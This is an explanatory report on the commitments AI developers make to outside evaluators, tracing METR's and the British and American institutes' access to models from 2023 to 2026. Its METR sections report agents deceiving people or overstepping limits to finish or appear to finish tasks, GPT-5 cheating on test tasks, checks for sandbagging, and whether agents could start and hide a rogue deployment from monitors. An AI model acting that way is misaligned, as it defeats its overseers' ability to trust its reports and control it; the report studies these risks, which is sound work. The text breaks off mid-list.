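# Commitments by AI developers to outside evaluators and partners, and whether they sustain cooperation on safety

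## What developers promise their partners, and why it matters whether they keep the promise

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rely on outsiders to help find out how dangerous those models are. Outside organisations test a model before its release, academics write questions that measure its abilities, volunteers try to make it misbehave, and businesses that use it find faults that laboratory tests missed. Developers make commitments to get this help. A commitment here means a developer's statement that it will give a partner access to a model, share information, pay, keep a secret, let the partner publish, or continue supplying a service.

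Outsiders matter because buyers cannot check a model's safety for themselves, just as they cannot check the software that flies an aircraft. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, made that comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like, because each week of testing may lose them their lead over a rival. An outside test can give buyers and governments information they could not otherwise get, provided that the developer lets the testers work properly. A partner whom the developer lets down may accept worse terms, protest or leave, and each of these changes what the public learns about the model.

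### Four kinds of partner

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. Some are private, such as METR and Apollo Research. Governments run others, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These evaluators run tests that the developer's staff did not think of, and customers may trust their findings more than the company's own. In return, they need more than access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and the model access. It adds two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can continue their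 work from one model to the next.

People who write or translate test questions, or mark the answers, need to know who will use their work, and they often have little say over it. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model. They also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that no group that designed the tests without controlling the computers, money or model access had more than partial independence. The study covered public institutes and research groups, so the finding does not apply directly to people who write questions for a developer. Those people may have even less leverage, because once they hand over the questions they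 have nothing left to withhold.

Independent testers, including academics, security researchers and sometimes artists with early access, work without a lasting contract. They find things nobody asked them to look for. A developer can close their accounts or threaten them with legal action, so researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a model in good faith.

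Deployers are the companies and public bodies that build a developer's model into their own products or work. They pay the developer, and their daily use exposes faults at a scale no evaluator can match. They mainly need the service to continue on terms they can plan around, because a firm that designed its product around one model may have to rebuild it if the developer cuts off access.

### Who can enforce the promise

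A public pledge is not made to any one party. In its 2018 charter, in a passage that Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Any critic can publicly hold the company to those words, but it is hard to see who could sue over them, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was close enough. The same goes for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, a set of company pledges that include outside evaluation. A developer that breaks such a pledge mainly damages its own reputation.

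Either party to a written agreement can sue if the other breaks it. The agreement usually binds the partner too, through a non-disclosure clause. The right to sue helps less when time is short. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) reports that nearly three years after the American manufacturer Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts gave them. An evaluator with a few weeks before a model's release cannot wait that long. Still, developers have their own reason to sign. Thomas Schelling, the economist behind much of the theory of commitment, observed that a firm that can be sued finds it easier to make a promise that others believe.

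A regulator can enforce a legal duty even when the evaluator would rather keep quiet to protect its relationship with the developer. But the duty has to be specific, and the wording can be loose. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and time. The Code does not spell out what kinds of access that means in practice.

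### Degrees of access

At the lowest level of access, evaluators test the public product after release, like any customer. Filters may then hide what the model can do, query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics, and any harm may already have happened. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three higher levels of access and matches them to the three standards of "appropriate" in the European Code.

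| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to earlier checkpoints and to a version without refusal training; the chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and left out of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, short statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, and log-probabilities | All of AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
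| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers often hide it from ordinary users, but evaluators who can read it can tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing. Log-probabilities give the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which lets evaluators estimate how often a rare answer would appear without asking thousands of times. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs, and gradients are the values used to adjust it during training.

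Practice in January 2026 fell well short of the top of the table. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, or shown them more of its training data than AL1 calls for. They also found no outside evaluator who had worked with a closed model's internals. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have missed private arrangements.

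Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with log-probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture. One who fine-tunes the model or probes its filters learns how to get round them, and that knowledge could leak. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time. A longer test may delay a release, or the developer may change the model so much in those 20 days that the evaluators will have tested a different one. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire and recording what they open. They call AL2 "clearly within reach". They also argue, less convincingly, that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks because companies already arrange outside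 tests voluntarily. That shows only that companies find the present, narrower access worthwhile.

The three levels cover the model, documents and timing, but not access to people. An evaluator can also ask to interview a developer's staff, read their internal messages or work alongside them inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Employee-level access means access to tools, documents and colleagues close to what the company's own risk staff have. It can reveal things that querying a model cannot, such as whether a team raised a concern and what its managers did about it. It also exposes far more of the company's secrets.

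### When trusting pays

A partner has to decide whether to rely on a promise before it knows whether the developer will keep it. A short formula can express the reasoning behind that decision. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose the partner spends *c* up front, on staff time or on building tests for this one model. If the developer keeps its promise, the partner gains *b*. If the developer breaks it, the partner loses a further *d*, perhaps because its name now stands on a test it could not do properly. With *p* for the chance that the developer keeps its word, the partner expects *pb* − (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. That is above zero when

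*p* > (*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *d*).

With *c* = 2, *b* = 5 and *d* = 3, the threshold is 5/8, or 0.625, so a partner who thinks there is a one-half chance that the developer will keep its promise should decline. Suppose a small pilot, like those METR started with, lowers the up-front cost *c* to 0.5 and leaves *b* and *d* unchanged. The threshold then drops to 3.5/8, about 0.44, and the same partner should accept.

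A pilot that shrinks *b* and *d* in the same proportion as *c* leaves the threshold at 0.625. But it still helps, because the partner can see how the developer behaves while little is at stake and revise *p* before risking more. Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into small parts for this reason.

The formula is a simple case of one that Askell and colleagues wrote for two AI companies, each of which would invest in safety if it trusted the other to do so. They list high trust (*p*), a large shared gain (*b*) and low exposure to betrayal (*c* and *d* together) among the factors that make cooperation more likely. They also list a high cost when nobody cooperates, which matters for evaluators motivated by safety. If such an evaluator thinks that even a curtailed test is better than none, and sets the harm of staying away at 1, the threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.5, so the people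 who care most about the outcome will accept the least reliable promises.

### When keeping the promise pays

A developer's temptation to break a promise usually comes after the partner has committed itself. Klein and colleagues give the example of a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher at $5,500 a day, when the next-best customer nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can find an excuse to push the price down to just above $3,500, and the printer will still do better to keep printing than to switch. Economists call this hold-up, and the printer could lose up to $2,000 a day to it. An evaluator that has built its test software around one developer's systems, or a deployer that has built a product on one model, is in the printer's position.

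Klein and colleagues argue that the more money is open to hold-up, the likelier it is that one owner will take over both sides of the deal; newspapers, they note, generally own their presses. A developer cannot take over an evaluator without ending its independence. For parties that stay separate, Klein and colleagues count the future business that a cheat would lose as a major protection alongside the courts, though one that costs more to provide as the sum at stake grows. Let *g* be the developer's one-time gain from breaking its word, say by releasing a model two weeks before the promised tests end. Let *v* be what cooperation is worth to it in each later period, and δ the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. The weight is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. The future of the relationship is then worth δ*v* + δ²*v* and so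 on, and the developer does better to keep its word when

*g* ≤ δ*v* / (1 − δ).

With *v* = 1 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side, the value of future business, is 4. The developer will resist a temptation worth 3 and give in to one worth 5. At δ = 0.5 the value falls to 1, which is one way to see why promises are harder to keep during a race to release the next model. A known end date is worse because there is no future business to lose in the last round, and if both sides foresee that, trust can unravel back to the first round. Klein and colleagues name two remedies, an outside enforcer and a reputation that the firm needs for its dealings with others.

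All this assumes that the partner leaves when the developer breaks its word. The usual terms come from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes exit, leaving an organisation that is letting you down, from voice, staying and complaining. If the partner would leave only one time in four, the developer's expected loss in the example falls from 4 to 1. If the developer knows that the partner will never leave, the expected loss falls to zero, and any gain makes breaking the promise worthwhile.

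Partners often cannot credibly threaten to leave, because an evaluator that leaves loses the access it needs for its work. According to research cited by Adan and colleagues, scholars who depend on the technology industry's computers and models face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them. Credits that a developer gives for using its models create a mild form of the same dependence, because the developer can withdraw them. And if another evaluator is ready to step in, the developer loses only the difference in value between the two.

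Speaking out can make up for some of this. If a published complaint would lower the developer's payoff by 2 because customers and regulators would trust it less, even a partner that will never leave can deter any breach that would gain the developer less than 2. The partner must be free to say what happened, though. A non-disclosure clause that covers the terms of access as well as the company's secrets prevents that, and an evaluator bound by one can leave without the public learning why.

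A partner also has to be sure that the developer broke its promise. A company that cuts off access may be hiding a bad result or closing a real security hole, and the two can look alike from outside. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this uncertainty, as well as companies that fall short unintentionally. They note that some forgiveness can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, since one misread act can start a spiral of mutual distrust.

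## METR's evaluations from the first pilots to the 2026 risk reports

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, has tested models in partnership with AI developers since early 2023. It has complained several times about the terms of these partnerships but has never publicly broken with a developer over them, so its record helps show whether a partner that stays gets better treatment over time.

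METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It became independent in December 2023 and took its current name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, according to its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications.

### The 2023 pilots

In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals test GPT-4 and Claude before release. The team looked for what OpenAI called power-seeking abilities, roughly whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. It also did not let the team fine-tune the models, though a model that fails at a task may manage it after some extra training. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4, that ARC would have to test the final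 model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these abilities in the released version.

ARC Evals worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It published a report on both models in March 2023, but presumably needed the companies' consent to do so. Neither company had formally agreed to let the results affect its decision to release its model.

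Some people nonetheless took METR for an auditor, and in 2024 METR publicly corrected them. "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," it wrote, describing its work as informal pilots or research collaborations. One of its staff later explained that METR did not want to "accidentally safety-wash", meaning to give developers credit for oversight that did not exist. Some readers believed that METR had official relationships with all the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. METR was protecting its own reputation, which is part of *d* in the earlier formula.

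An online survey of developers' public statements in 2024 found no sign that METR had received special access to any model since the first half of 2023. It found one recent case of a developer sharing a model with a dangerous-capability evaluator before release, in which Google DeepMind gave Britain's AISI access that the survey described as minimal. Google had also let other outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, with the option to turn off its safety filters. The survey relied on public information, so it could have missed private arrangements.

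The companies and METR explained the gap differently. Anthropic had said working with METR took significant science and engineering support. Someone who knew the collaboration recalled that Anthropic was overhauling its systems for running models at the time, that keeping a test model online with proper access controls was a burden, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. METR's staff member acknowledged that the group could not promise thorough tests for every company at short notice, but thought the companies' reluctance to share was the bigger obstacle, since reviewing a test plan or placing one observer inside a company would take METR far less work than a full evaluation.

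METR lists seven reports that it wrote in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between August 2024 and April 2025, after none in the previous 17 months. The public was already using GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet when METR reported on them. In early 2025 METR also tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without their developer's involvement.

### How long the tests lasted

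In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, a story Semafor relayed in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. Readers can check part of this against METR's own reports.

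| Model | METR's report | Time METR had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week before release, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | One week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | "A relatively short time", in METR's words |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |

Newspaper reports of short testing periods that spring were accurate. METR's account of its one-week window for GPT-4.5 came from OpenAI's own system card, so OpenAI did not dispute it. METR had no more time with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that OpenAI was not the only developer in a hurry.

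Short tests tend to make models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they are. METR tested o3 and o4-mini only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes the past look better than it was, because ARC Evals never tested the final model. Testing times also did not shrink steadily. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the Substack writer miclchen collected dates from system cards and evaluators' reports, OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had access for 20 working days before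 the release, exactly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues later proposed, but only 16 before its preliminary results were due. The time then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. OpenAI appears to set the time separately for each model.

OpenAI also gave METR more information about GPT-5. METR could use an AI system to read the model's reasoning, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) this revealed many cases of cheating on the test tasks. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a written "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Even so, METR assessed only whether the model could cause a catastrophic loss of control, not its alignment or its potential for misuse.

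### Reviewing the developer's own case

METR had argued since January 2025 that testing before public release was not enough. A developer's staff use a new model before customers do, so a test timed to the release can come too late to catch problems inside the company. To assess this risk, METR needed to know how the developer used and supervised its own models.

METR's reviews of risk reports started with Anthropic's, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers what Anthropic cut from the public version. METR found the evidence there generally clear.

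METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests of the model.

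Anthropic planned changes to the report in response to METR's first review, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. METR published both and told readers to rely on the first, which judged the report as originally submitted. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes without the public learning of them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a single pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out what might go wrong with the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that these companies used internally. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure the project and negotiate the agreements, so it began more formally than the 2023 pilots had. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its findings in May.

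Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

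The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The companies saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR's central question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity:

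- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.
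- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The most advanced models still did their hardest thinking in readable language, so METR thought that monitoring their reasoning would probably work.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, adds that METR's access was deep enough to put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

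METR based its confidence in monitoring partly on the companies' own statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable, and also on its experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be.

METR also disclosed ways its process could have kept information from readers. Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the non-public information about itself. All four named companies stayed, but if a fifth had joined and left after reading its private report, the public would not know. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It challenged relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite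 comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore cannot easily tell whether one company supervised its agents much less carefully than another.

METR attributed these choices to its need for strong working relationships and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The option of a silent exit probably made it easier for companies to join, because they could change their minds without public embarrassment. It also weakened METR's bargaining position, because a company unhappy with a passage could leave just as quietly and take its evidence with it, and METR would bear most of the loss.

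### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next exercise went much further into the data of a single company, Anthropic, to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR sent four researchers. They interviewed staff and saw results for unreleased models and data on training and computing power.

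METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It also warned that the benchmark index behind its estimate may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

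METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because inside access let METR include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.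 As Infobae reported, METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument has some force, because a report about dangerous acceleration could itself cause more of it. The same argument would also suit a company that wanted to protect its lead over competitors.

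Within days of the redactions, OpenAI published its own study, which Mother Jones described as containing richer data. On a similar measure, the study found only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress. The two companies may really differ, or they may have measured different things, and outside researchers will struggle to work out which without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

METR questioned Anthropic's assessment of itself despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

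METR's independence came under scrutiny too. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and now requires researchers in that position to step aside. It said none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time. In May, it had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Publication terms did not improve steadily from one project to the next. On 20 October, while the exercise was still under way, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its comments. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced an agreement that lets METR publish without prior approval,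 subject to limited redactions (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*), but the review had started under the older terms.

### Why access deepened while METR stayed

METR never left, and nothing on the public record suggests that it threatened to. The small steps that Schelling recommended may be part of the reason. Anthropic showed METR one unredacted report, then another, then, alongside three other developers, its internal models, and then its training data. A METR researcher also worked inside the company for a few weeks in early 2026. At each stage, Anthropic could see how METR had handled earlier confidential information before it risked sharing more.

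METR also worked to make it safe for companies to share material with it, and published its approach to protecting confidential information on 17 February, the day after the four-company assessment began. At the end of August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Its researchers were at Anthropic at the time and stayed for another two months.

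Criticism did not end METR's access either, at least at Anthropic. METR called the company's evidence inadequate in May and was examining Anthropic's internal data by August. This is the best evidence that an evaluator can object in public and keep its access, though METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May. A company might react differently to an evaluator that called its models unsafe.

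The developers had their own reasons to give METR access. McCandlish said that Anthropic had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to speed up, and that the public needed an outside view of what was happening. A credible outside report was also clearly useful to the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Public alarm over the July breach of Hugging Face, which METR later helped to investigate, may have encouraged developers to allow more outside scrutiny, but it cannot explain the four-company pilot, which METR had already finished.

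METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure, but developers still control its access to their unreleased models, training records and staff. It can test public models after release whether or not the developer cooperates, as it did with DeepSeek's, and publish what it finds. The more internal access its work requires, the more METR depends on the company's goodwill, and its restraint in the Frontier Risk Report suggests that this dependence already affects what it publishes.

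The gains are also uneven across companies. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but the assessment it published in November covered only Anthropic. Its list of publications up to that point includes no further work with Google or Meta.

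## Agreements with government institutes in Britain and the United States

METR can only ask developers for access, while a government can also require it by law, stop buying from companies that refuse, and offer classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. Britain and the United States have still relied on voluntary promises, so their record since 2023 shows how much this leverage matters when governments hold it in reserve.

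### The access pledges around Bletchley

In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). Because the promise was for early "or" priority access, a company could arguably have met it by giving British researchers priority access to a model already on sale.

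Sunak went further that November, when he hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" Britain had to their models. He also said that a new AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, would be ready to assess the next generation of models before release. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* quoted him as saying that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". It added that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be needed in time.

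The agreed text committed the companies to much less. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognised the importance of working with governments on testing and accepted that developers have a responsibility to test their own models. Governments took responsibility for ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and everyone present expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The statement did not require companies to hand over models and set no penalty for refusing.

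Others still believed that the companies had made a firm promise. *Safety first?*, published about six months later by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, stated that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give AISI their latest models before release. Sunak's June announcement had named three companies, not including Microsoft.

### What the British institute received in 2024

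In the spring of 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had let AISI test models before release but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised the report, added that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model publicly available, without first giving the institute time to test it.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clegg's answer was consistent with the Bletchley statement, which had left each government responsible for the models developed in its own country.

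Politico may have underestimated what the companies were sharing. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a February 2024 entry announcing that the institute had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, though the entry names no developer. A blogger who tracked the commitments also heard privately, from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was badly wrong and that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to explain why. If so, confidentiality made the companies look less cooperative than they were.

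In June, AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them. Within a few months, Anthropic had gone from calling such testing very difficult to arranging it, without any change in the law.

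### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, gives the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

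That last promise is the strictest in the text, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The promises about outsiders are looser. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They should explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. A company can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if the harm from revealing commercial secrets would be out of proportion to the benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, including its "home government", "as appropriate".

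The text defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the sixteen original signatories had its headquarters in Britain, because the signatory was Google and not its London subsidiary DeepMind. The government that had done most to arrange the pledges therefore had no special claim to information under them. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, took up the gaps in this clause in a paper whose title asks who should receive what: Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

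The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why, but some seem to have changed it without doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the resulting documents, found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification and that most had no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions.

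### The August 2024 memorandums

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, had more specific agreements. It signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to get access to "major new models" before and after release, do joint research, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

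NIST's announcement included no minimum testing time, no definition of "major" and no consequence for a company that released a model without sharing it first. OpenAI has since described its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. But unlike the Bletchley statement, the promise had a named recipient and covered future models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", SC Media reported. Clegg had made a similar argument, although OpenAI went on to work closely with the British as well.

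Anthropic and OpenAI both followed through on their agreements. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the evaluation in November 2024, and did the same with OpenAI's o1 in December.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had looked like the most cooperative developer in Politico's account. A year later, on 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. It published a short card 22 days later and expanded it to 17 pages on 28 April. The expanded card included results showing significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google later told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, and that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it to the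 public.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback before the production launch, when the company would publish the tests it had already run. A report on a model that is about to change goes out of date quickly, but days earlier Google had offered this model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and any harm a test might have caught could have reached them.

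On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to disclose who the outside testers were and when they ran their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Baroness Kidron, one of the signatories, wrote in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) that voluntary safety promises only work if they are transparent. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outsiders had checked the model.

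Google's defence fits the wording of the Seoul text better than its purpose. The text sets no deadline for reports and does not require companies to name testers. Google's defence is weaker under its July 2023 White House pledge to publish reports for all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. That pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Neither pledge gave anyone the power to penalise Google, but it received some bad press.

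Other developers had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch and declined to write one for GPT-4.1, arguing it was not a frontier model. By the time of the letter, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July. PauseAI's British director said his group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

### What OpenAI opened to the two institutes

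The same year also produced the most detailed public account of a government institute's access. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company describes letting AISI attack its safeguards against biological misuse from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI received:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not public
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with certain guardrails removed
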